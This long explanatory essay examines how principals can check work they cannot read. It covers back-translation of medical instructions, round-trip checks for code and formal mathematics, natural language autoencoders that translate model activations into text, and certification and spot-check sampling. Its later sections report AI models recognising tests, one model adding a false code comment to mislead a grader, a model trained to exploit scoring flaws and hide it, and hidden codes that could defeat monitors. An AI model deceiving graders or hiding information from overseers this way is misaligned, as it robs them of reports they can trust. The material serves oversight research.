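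The trained model had learned what English manuals usually contain. In one test sentence, the planted error weakened the Estonian for "used oil must be collected" to "should be collected", but the trained model still wrote "must" in English. In its training material, English instructions often had "must" where the other language had no equivalent, so the model learned to add it. In a small blind check, Oksanen could see the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

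These results closely match the worked example. If 10% of translations contain a weakened obligation, and good translations raise alerts as often as Oksanen's unaltered sentences did, a translation whose back-translation matches the original still has a 0.9% chance of containing a weakened obligation with the untrained model and an 8.6% chance with the trained one. These figures come from one manufacturer and a small model, and larger models may behave differently. But the cause is not specific to tractors, since hospitals also have large archives of similar instructions, and a company selling to hospitals has good reason to train a translation model on them.

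Oksanen also trained the same model to read both texts and report any difference. It found 90% of the errors and raised alerts on only 3% of unaltered sentences, which supports asking a bilingual reader directly. But it never noticed when a torque in newton metres became a force in newtons, whereas a simple program that compared numbers and units caught every such change. And when Oksanen examined 20 of the model's alerts on real Finnish translations, 19 were false, mostly because it mistook a normal Finnish way of expressing "must" for "should" or failed to see that a positive phrase could replace a negative one. An English reader could not have told from the alerts that they were false.

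Back-translation should work well for catching a careless translator's omissions, because a back-translator has little reason to invent a missing phrase. In Oksanen's check, all 19 conditions missing from the altered sentences were also missing from the English back-translations. Honest misunderstandings are harder to catch because the back-translator may share them, especially if one program translates in both directions. Using different programs does not necessarily solve this. Aiken (2010) quotes researchers who found that round-trip translation could not measure translation quality even when they combined several programs. Two human reviewers can also overlook the same errors.

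Whether back-translation can catch deliberate deception largely depends on whether the agent also does the back-translation, as an interpreter does when repeating the message back to the doctor. An independent back-translator is harder to fool, but a dishonest translator with access to the same program could try dozens of wordings and keep a harmful one whose back-translation looks harmless. Training can also teach a model to make errors that back-translation hides, without anyone intending it. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses round-trip translation as the training signal, so a model trained this way is rewarded for translations whose errors disappear in the back-translation.

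### What happens when people use it

All these rates describe the texts, but somebody still has to notice a difference and decide what to do about it. *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2020) reports a pilot study in which eight Czech speakers with little or no German had to write messages in German. They typed in Czech, saw the German and a back-translation, and rewrote the Czech until they were satisfied. A fluent German speaker rated the results from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average improved from 3.85 for the first plausible attempt to 2.77 for the final version. Yet 24% of the final versions the writers accepted were rated 5. The study had no comparison group working without back-translation, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

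Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. Their 52 participants completed 2,486 tasks in which they wrote messages in Czech or Estonian for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. The software randomly varied whether they saw a back-translation, highlighting of words that might be wrong, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these. Native speakers then rated the translations.

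Back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Translation quality rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Confidence was a poor guide to quality, as the correlation between them was 0.14.

One reason the extra information did not help more is that most of the translations were already good, averaging 4.19 out of 5. Another is that participants drifted from the message they were supposed to send. When they revised a complete draft with only back-translation to help them, their revisions made the translation 0.33 points more faithful to what they had typed, but what they had typed moved 0.24 points away from the intended message. Someone whose hotel request keeps coming back garbled will often simplify it, and may end up with an excellent translation of a slightly different request. Some revisions did help. One participant's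 "I teach my son English" had been translated into Czech with the word for an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it.

Doctors cannot freely rewrite a diagnosis, and they mostly need to decide whether to give a patient the translated instructions. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate. The participants first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. They then went through the sentences again. This time, 35 physicians had a back-translation by Google, and 30 had quality estimation, which scores a translation automatically without comparing it to a correct version. They saw the score as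 one of three labels, ranging from a consistent meaning to one that missed significant parts.

Mehandru and colleagues measured performance with confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds a physician's confidence for a right decision and subtracts it for a wrong one. Back-translation made no real difference to the score, which averaged 8.6 with it and 7.9 without help. Quality estimation worked better, raising the score from 11.2 to 19.6.

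But back-translation worked better than quality estimation on translations that could seriously harm a patient. When a sentence told the patient to start two antibiotics at specific doses, 94% of the physicians with back-translation correctly refused to hand over the faulty Chinese version, compared with 53% of those with quality estimation. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

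Quality estimation programs learn to predict how people would rate a translation overall, and one wrong word in a long sentence may barely affect that rating. The program in this study labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original. A back-translation, by contrast, can show the wrong word to a physician who knows how it would affect the patient, though it does not always do so. For a sentence that told patients to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, only 31% of the physicians with back-translation refused the faulty version, perhaps because the back-translation looked fine.

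### Questions instead of whole texts

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared back-translation with three other kinds of help. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and asked them to imagine sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them bad, first without help and then with one of the four kinds.

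One group saw highlights on Spanish words that a quality estimation program flagged as wrong. Another read a language model's short assessment of the translation. A third saw a back-translation. The last saw a table of questions and answers. A language model wrote the questions about the English original and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original gives a quarantine of 14 days and the back-translation gives 4, the two answers to "How long is the quarantine?" will differ, so the reader doesn't have to search a paragraph for the discrepancy.

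| Help shown | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Bad translations rejected | Good translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 46% → 53% | 74% → 76% |
| AI explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% |
| Back-translation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 51% → 62% | 69% → 81% |
| Question-and-answer table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 54% → 69% | 77% → 84% |

The percentages in the last two columns come from the counts of individual decisions in Ki and colleagues' appendix, and differ slightly from their reported averages. The group given question-and-answer tables had the highest final accuracy, but it was already ahead before it received any help. Back-translation produced a slightly larger improvement, and the difference in final accuracy between the two was not statistically significant. The tables depend on a back-translation, so they share its main weakness.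 If the back-translator repairs an error, both answers will agree and the table will not show the error.

The highlights helped least, perhaps because, as two participants pointed out, knowing that a Spanish word may be wrong is not much use to someone who does not know what it means. Participants found the AI explanations as helpful as back-translation, but the explanations led them to abandon a correct decision 13% of the time, compared with 7% for back-translation.

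### Do people just reject more?

The physicians' high detection rates could partly reflect a general reluctance to hand over any translation. A reader who rejected every translation would catch every dangerous error but be useless. Machine back-translations often sound clumsy even when the translation is fine. Mehandru and colleagues give the example of a patient who "had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed", which came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the doctor can learn nothing about the translation from the change from past to present, but the change could easily make them distrust it.

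The physicians' results partly fit this explanation. The group with back-translation did better than the other group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones, and its overall score hardly changed. They also had little confidence in using Google Translate in their clinical work, rating it 1.6 out of 5 on average, while the other group rated the quality estimation system 2.6. But most of them accepted the faulty warning about ibuprofen, so they were not refusing everything. The published results do not show how many good translations each group refused before and after receiving help, which we would need to know to separate better judgement from greater caution.

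In an experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants shown back-translations made 360 decisions in each of two rounds and rejected 146 translations both times, but in the second round they caught more of the bad translations and accepted more of the good ones. Back-translation therefore improved their judgement in this experiment without making them more cautious. AI explanations led participants to reject more translations, with rejections rising from 144 to 179. Those participants caught many more bad translations but also rejected a few more good ones.

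The errors in the two experiments also had different origins. Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate in both directions, so the second translation could cancel out an error made in the first. For their bad translations, Ki and colleagues used correct human translations into which researchers had inserted mistakes, and Google Translate only translated them back. This is probably close to the best case for back-translation, but people still accepted 38% of the bad translations.

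Both experiments also contained far more bad translations than most users would meet, so it is hard to say what would happen in a hospital. If people behaved as they did in the experiment by Ki and colleagues but only 10% of translations were bad, about 7% of the translations they accepted without help would be bad, compared with about 5% with back-translation. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than the fall to 2.7% in the worked example, which assumed that readers act correctly on every match and mismatch. They would also reject nearly three good translations for every bad one they rejected. A hospital could pass the rejected translations to a bilingual colleague for a second look, but if none were on call, those patients would go home with nothing they could read.

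## Does the round-trip check work for code, formal mathematics and a model's internal states?

The doctor with the Chinese discharge sheet starts from an English text and compares it with the English that comes back. A round trip can also start from something the principal cannot read, such as a program. A model describes the program in English and then rebuilds it from the description, and a computer compares the two programs. The manager gets the English description and a score that shows whether it contained enough to rebuild the program. A description can still pass with false statements in it if they don't affect the rebuilt program.

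### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, tested the round-trip check on short stretches of code. A model described each stretch in at most 128 characters. The researchers then replaced the code with the description and had the same model write new code from it. The round trip succeeded if the program still passed its existing tests.

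The round-trip check for code was meant as a low-effort way to compare models, and it worked well for that. Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with the usual score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models are long out of date, and the best completed only 40% of the round trips. But, as with translation, a measure that ranks models well may reveal little about a single piece of work.

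A round trip can succeed with a useless description if the model can guess the missing code from the code around it. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." Gemini Nano 2, a small Google model, completed 19% of the round trips with its own descriptions and 15% with the empty comment, so its descriptions helped very little. For the best model, the figures were 40% and 10%. The same comparison for discharge sheets would show how much of an instruction a back-translator can guess when the important Chinese words are blanked out.

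Tests are also a weak way to compare two programs. Allamanis and colleagues sampled only lines of open-source code that the projects' tests ran, yet for about 40% of the samples, deleting the lines did not change the test results. If a billing program charges some customers twice in February and no test covers this, the description can omit the double charge and the rebuilt program will still pass.

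In another experiment, models described changes to code instead of the code itself. One description said that a change replaced "localhost" with a numerical address "to avoid potential conflicts on a dual-stacked machine". The model rebuilt the change exactly from this description, but it also did so from two others that gave no reason, so the match is no evidence that the stated reason was right. A manager deciding whether to approve the change might care more about the reason than about the address.

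Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model trained on the round-trip score could learn to get a perfect score by copying the code into its description. A manager would at least notice this, because the description would be as unreadable as the program.

### Putting formal mathematics back into English

Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a program to check the proofs. The program confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original mathematics. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Lean users quickly disputed the claim. For one book, Meta's paper gave a figure of 56% of the target statements, while a critic, Jack McCarthy, said none were accurate.

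Someone who knows the mathematics but not Lean can ask a model to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. *FMC* (2025), which describes a system for translating competition problems into Lean, uses this check because models are better at reading Lean than at writing it.

They still make mistakes when reading it. *Herald* (2024) gives the example of a topology exercise that asks for a proof that if a product of spaces has a property called regularity, so does each of the spaces. The Lean version was correct, but the check rejected it because the back-translation reversed the implication. The reversed version is a standard theorem, and the back-translator may have written what it expected to read, as the model trained on tractor manuals did with "must". If the exercise had asked for the standard theorem and the Lean had stated the reverse, the same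 habit would have hidden the error.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the check on whole textbooks. The paper audits the team's own Lean translation of a book on numerical methods (OpenMath) and two projects by other groups (M2F and RepoProver). A DeepSeek model that saw only the Lean translated each statement back into English, and an OpenAI model judged whether this English version implied the original statement. For comparison, the DeepSeek model also judged the Lean directly against the original.

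| Project | Errors flagged by round trip | Errors flagged by direct reading | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 40% | 42% | 73% |
| M2F | 26% | 25% | 75% |
| RepoProver | 19% | 18% | 78% |

The two methods flagged similar numbers of statements, but often different ones. In RepoProver, two judges flagging statements at random at these rates would agree about 70% of the time. The agreement figures imply that the round trip flagged about 43% of the statements the direct judge flagged in RepoProver, about half in M2F and about 65% in OpenMath. Even this overlap could overstate how well the round trip works, because the same DeepSeek model read the Lean for both methods and could have misread it in the same way.

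The direct judge also makes mistakes, so these figures are not yet detection rates. Two of the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts on OpenMath. They agreed with all ten where it had found no problem and with eight of the ten where it had found one. If that sample is typical, the round trip missed between a fifth and just over two-fifths of the real errors that the direct judge found.

An English version of the Lean code ought to reveal many of the errors. One theorem in the textbook covers matrices of any size, but the Lean code proves it only for sizes one to seven. In other places, the code defines only one of three quantities or adds an assumption that isn't in the textbook.

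False alarms become a bigger problem as the translators improve. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used two models from different families to judge Lean statements without a back-translation. The Lean program accepted 87.2% of the statements from one AI agent, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap. But for two other models, another review found translation errors in only 4 of 54 rejections, so a principal who relied on the judges there would have sent back 50 sound statements along with the 4 bad ones.

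### Turning a model's activations into text

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English and uses a round trip to train the translator.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with three copies of the same model. The first stays fixed and reads ordinary text while the researchers record its activations, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The second, the verbaliser, receives one activation, which is a list of numbers, in place of a word in its instructions. It writes a few paragraphs about the activation without seeing the text that produced it. The third, the reconstructor, reads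 only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

If *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) the verbaliser's text and *R*(*V*(*h*)) the rebuilt activation, training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the first and the last:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

The reconstructor learns from the correct answer, since the researchers have the original activation. The verbaliser has no correct text to learn from. It learns by trial and error, with training making it more likely to write the kind of text from which the reconstructor gets close. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

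1 − *L* / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another Claude model read passages of text and summarise what a model would need to keep in mind to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this initial training, the pair explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and training on the round trip raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. That is a lot to recover from a few paragraphs, but the formula does not require the text to be true or even readable.

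### What the descriptions have revealed

The best evidence that the descriptions contain real information comes from cases researchers could check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

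The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" before the model had reached the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and shifted the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description had captured something the model was using, though half of the description could have been wrong without affecting the result.

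Descriptions might also help to separate honest mistakes from deception. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead a grader. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Another method of tracing the model's computation confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance, but could not confirm whether "deception" was the right word.

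Anthropic's main use of the method has been to find out whether models suspect they are being tested. For each conversation, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the conversation if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of conversations on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

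Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rates moved as they should. Making test questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests. Pushing the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested raised the rate on all six tests, and pushing them the other way lowered it. These results are good evidence that the rates track something real. But the choice of 50 points and the rule that one mention is enough are arbitrary, so the 26% figure is useful mainly for comparison with other rates. The method also misses cases. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

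The auditing results are positive but modest. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. An AI auditor then tried to work out the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn partly on its own memory of the documents. The researchers could also tell which attempts had succeeded because they already knew the answer, whereas someone auditing a real model would not.

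### Invented details

The verbaliser also makes things up. While Claude was writing the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstruction. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more reliable. An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which can be checked against the original text.

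Training does little to remove these errors because most of them do not affect the score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly available verbaliser, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test is not very sensitive. In a control experiment, when the activation did contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. But even if it misses specific claims just as often, the reconstruction would depend on fewer than a tenth of them. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the description's general subject.

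Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found something like this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The text from Chalnev's system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simpler tools were better at classifying what the activations contained.

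Anthropic uses such tools anyway, partly because the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or machine reader to check. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

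### When both directions share a code

Suppose a translator has learned to swap "left" and "right" when translating English into Chinese, and the back-translator has learned to swap them back. A consent form for removing the left kidney will name the right kidney in Chinese and the left kidney in the back-translation. The two English texts will match on every form the doctor checks, even though patients are consenting to the removal of the wrong kidney.

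The same thing works for any code that the second translator can undo. Let *F* be an honest translation, *G* an honest back-translation and *c* a reversible change to the text in between, such as swapping "left" and "right". If the translator applies *c* and the back-translator reverses it, the text *x* comes back as

*G*(*c*⁻¹(*c*(*F*(*x*)))) = *G*(*F*(*x*)).

The round trip gives the same result as an honest one, so its score cannot distinguish the two, however many texts it covers. Two people working separately are unlikely to develop such matching habits, but two models that learn together easily can, because each adapts to the other.

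Training can also reward such codes. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training rewarded it for producing realistic maps and for recovering the original photographs from them. But an ordinary street map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so it does not contain enough to rebuild the photograph. The system hid the missing details in the map as variations too faint for people to see. In one example, a roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, and the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph.

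Chu and colleagues confirmed this by disturbing the maps slightly. Changing the brightness by about three levels out of 256 ruined the rebuilt photographs, and so did saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. Hiding information in an ordinary-looking image or text is called steganography. It arose unintentionally here, because training rewarded the reconstruction and did not penalise the hidden signal.

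An activation likewise contains more than a few paragraphs can easily express. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the summaries that gave the verbaliser a readable start, and some runs turned into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. With the summaries, they found little evidence of hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, as expected if the reconstructor was using their ordinary meaning. They still think enough training would produce a code.

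Those tests would miss a code like the one in the kidney example. A paraphrase or French translation of "remove the right kidney" still names the right kidney, so the second translator can still turn it back into "left". Paraphrasing detects information hidden in spelling, word order or style, but it preserves false statements.

Dingeto found codes made of false statements in all five standard training runs on small artificial models. The texts followed fixed templates, so Dingeto knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. The reconstruction depended on the verbaliser's choice of words 30 to 80 percentage points more often than those words were true. In one case, the pair used the words for a fact that the model had not yet read, so the statement could not have described the activation. These toy models had only a few facts to report, and nobody has shown the same thing in the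 versions Anthropic uses.

### Making a code harder to keep

An independent back-translator is the most direct remedy. An ordinary reader of Chinese would translate the consent form as "right kidney", and the doctor would see the error at once. Dingeto did the equivalent by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. The reconstruction's dependence on the coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but its dependence on true statements held up, whereas a worse reconstructor would have lost both.

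With real activations, it is hard to find data to train the independent reconstructor on. Dingeto had descriptions known to be true, whereas Anthropic has summaries written by Claude. These are guesses about what a model's activations would represent, so a reconstructor trained on them might share the verbaliser's mistakes. The new reconstructor also stops being independent if developers then train the verbaliser against it, because the two can adapt to each other.

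Starting the verbaliser with readable writing makes it less likely to develop a code, as the garbled early runs suggest. Anthropic also penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting style. But the writing still got worse over training, and fluent statements can still be false.

Researchers can test descriptions more directly with facts they already know. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it texts and asked about the author's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the descriptions contained information that the model had but did not output when asked directly.

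They also found that better reconstruction did not always mean better descriptions. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the mathematical technique behind an answer fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction would get a worse tool for some purposes.

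Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in the last 50 steps of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout a long training run, the verbaliser learned to avoid false claims by being vague. The reward also covered only claims that a judge could verify from the text. They also tested whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is closer to the question of why a model did something. Results on this test did not improve after the early steps.

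Dingeto instead changed the model that produces the activations, training it to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple independent program could read. This also helped against deception. An attacker could avoid about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word by choosing the one that best preserved the reconstruction score. The independent program still ranked true words above false ones about 95% of the time, compared with 51%, or chance, for a model without the training. But the training gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set, so developers would have to know in advance which facts a dishonest agent might misreport.

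In all these experiments, the model under examination could not adapt to the verbaliser, because its weights were fixed while the verbaliser was trained to read its internal states. This is an advantage over asking the model to explain itself. Developers would lose that advantage if they trained the model until the descriptions stopped mentioning deception, because the training could teach the model to represent deception in a form the verbaliser does not detect.

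## What do certificates and spot checks prove about work nobody reads?

A hospital may hand out thousands of Chinese discharge sheets a year that none of its doctors can read. It might trust them because its translators passed an examination, because staff follow a set procedure, or because a bilingual colleague reads a few finished sheets every week. The examination shows what a translator could do on the day of the test, and the procedure shows how staff are supposed to produce a sheet. Only the weekly reading checks any of the sheets that patients take home.

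### Examining the interpreter

The US federal courts certify Spanish interpreters with one of the hardest exams in the profession. Candidates who pass a written test take an oral one, where they translate documents aloud, interpret questions and answers between a lawyer and a witness, and interpret speech while the speaker is still talking. Examiners mark selected words and phrases, such as numbers, slang and legal terms, and the pass mark is 80%. Only a small minority pass the oral test, so the certificate is good evidence of unusual skill, but an interpreter who only just passed got one in five of the marked items wrong.

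In *Interactional management in a simulated police interview* (2020), Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk had 100 trained interpreters and untrained English-Spanish bilinguals in Sydney interpret a police interview staged with professional actors. In a comparison published in 2018, they had found that trained interpreters performed significantly better than untrained bilinguals.

Most research of this kind has measured whether interpreters conveyed the content of each statement. *Interpreting in interrogations and in court* (Delahunty, 2019) reports that police officers rate interviews with an interpreter as high risk partly because they may also lose rapport with the suspect and control of the conversation. An interpreter's choice of words can also change how guilty a suspect seems. An examination that marks selected words and phrases tests little of this.

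Not every study has found that trained interpreters do better. Ewens, Vrij and colleagues ran experiments in several countries, including the UK, Russia, South Korea and the US, and concluded that untrained bilinguals performed just as well. The results may differ because researchers use "interpreter" for people with very different training. The clearest differences come from Australia, where interpreters are highly qualified. That would fit the American finding that professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a smaller share of harmful errors.

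None of these comparisons shows how much of the difference is due to training, since people who complete a course may have been better linguists to begin with. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to pay for its bilingual receptionists to take the course, but not to a court deciding whom to hire, because the qualification identifies better interpreters either way.

An examination is also better evidence of skill than of care or honesty. Nearly everyone tries hard in an examination, including people who will later be careless at work, and a dishonest interpreter can pass by interpreting accurately for an hour.

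### A model's examination

AI developers have their models tested in a similar way before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside organisations have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, testers checked, among other things, whether the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Testers of an earlier model, o3, received both early checkpoints (versions saved before training finished) and the final candidates for release, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Access to the final candidates matters because further training can change a model enough to make results from an early checkpoint misleading.

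A human interpreter who passes a test will be much the same the next day, but a company can replace a model overnight. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached users as an update to a model they already had. If a hospital's bilingual staff test a translation program in March and the supplier changes it in April, the hospital's certificate is for a program it no longer uses, though the name may be the same. The staff could keep their test sheets and run them again after every update. That would be less work than starting again, but someone would still have to read the new translations, and the result would mean little if the supplier had trained the program on those sheets.

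Even a thorough test of the final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it, so it may do damage before the test. Apollo, which tests AI systems for covert disobedience, cites a recent incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where staff use it.

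Apollo also objects that models may recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this in 26% of conversations on one set of programming problems. How much this matters depends on what is being tested. A model that doesn't know Armenian can't produce good Armenian even if it recognises a translation test, so a good score is believable. But a model that recognises a test can behave honestly during it, or deliberately fail at something its developers would consider dangerous. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is honest or lacks a dangerous skill than that it can translate.

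### Certifying the procedure

An inspector can check how an organisation works instead of examining people. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* (Arya, Hyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how access to interpreters varies between hospitals, even within a city. In Montreal, some hospitals have professional interpreters while others rely on relatives and bilingual staff. The Canadian Paediatric Society wants hospital accreditation standards to include interpreting services.

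This would probably help. Arya and colleagues cite two systematic reviews, of 21 and 36 studies, which found that professional interpreting improves patients' care and satisfaction. But accreditation would show only that a hospital has interpreters and a policy of using them, which an inspector could confirm without listening to an Armenian interpreter at work.

An American rule goes further and requires someone to read the work. Healthcare providers that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex or technical language. A discharge sheet about kidney medicine clearly qualifies. The US health department issued the rule in 2024 as part of its regulations for the Affordable Care Act, and it took effect that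 July. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulations' provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but its decision did not concern the translation provisions.

If hospitals follow the rule, the doctor has a trusted reader for every important sheet, which is better than any certificate. But it is hard to find one at two in the morning for a patient who reads only Haitian Creole. An inspector is also likely to check for the reviewer's signature rather than the quality of the review, so the inspection would probably miss a reviewer who skims because they have to approve 200 fluent translations in a day.

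### What 300 clean sheets show

To find out whether the procedure works, someone has to examine finished sheets. Suppose a bilingual doctor draws *n* of them at random and finds no serious error. If a share *p* of all the sheets contained one, the chance of drawing *n* clean sheets would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 sheets and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 1% or more of the sheets were bad, a clean sample of 300 would come up less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the sample supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

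*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A hundred clean sheets therefore support a rate below 3%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If the doctor finds one bad sheet among 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The result hardly depends on the total number of sheets, which makes sampling attractive for a company with more work than anyone can read. At the September rate of 30,000 merged changes a day, Anthropic could have engineers study 300 closely. If they found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of that day's changes were faulty, but that could still mean nearly 300 faulty changes.

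These limits assume that the reader recognises every error. A doctor who notices only half of the errors can claim a rate below 2% from 300 apparently clean sheets, not 1%. The limit also applies to all the sheets together, not to each language separately. If 280 of the 300 were in Spanish and 20 in Armenian, the clean result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 14% among Armenian sheets.

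Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, disastrous mistakes. If one sheet in 10,000 contains a mistake that would kill the patient, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. The doctor would have to read 30,000 sheets and find no such mistake to support the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000. It would make more sense to have someone read every sheet that mentions a blood thinner or another drug with a narrow safe dose, and to sample the rest.

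A sample can also go out of date. If the supplier updates the translation program after the doctor has read 200 of the 300 sheets, only the last 100 are evidence about the new version. The sample can go out of date even without an update, for example if the hospital opens a cancer ward whose instructions are harder to translate than anything in the sample.

The arithmetic also fails if the agent knows which work someone will check. An interpreter may notice an assessor in the room, but the hospital can choose which written translations to check after the translator has finished them.

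An AI company can likewise sample records of ordinary use. The model may treat any given task as a possible test, but it cannot predict which finished tasks a person will later read. These records are therefore better evidence of its normal conduct than an artificial test, although reviewing them afterward cannot prevent damage such as a deleted database.

Random selection is much less useful against a deceptive agent that needs to succeed only once. If a programmer hides a single back door among 10,000 changes and a reviewer reads 300 at random, there is a 97% chance that the reviewer won't read the change containing it, even if the programmer doesn't know which 300 will be read.

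### Auditors whom the polluters hired

Spot checks can estimate an error rate, and expecting a check may also change how people work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The principal was the state's pollution regulator, which could not measure every factory's emissions itself and relied on the auditors' reports.

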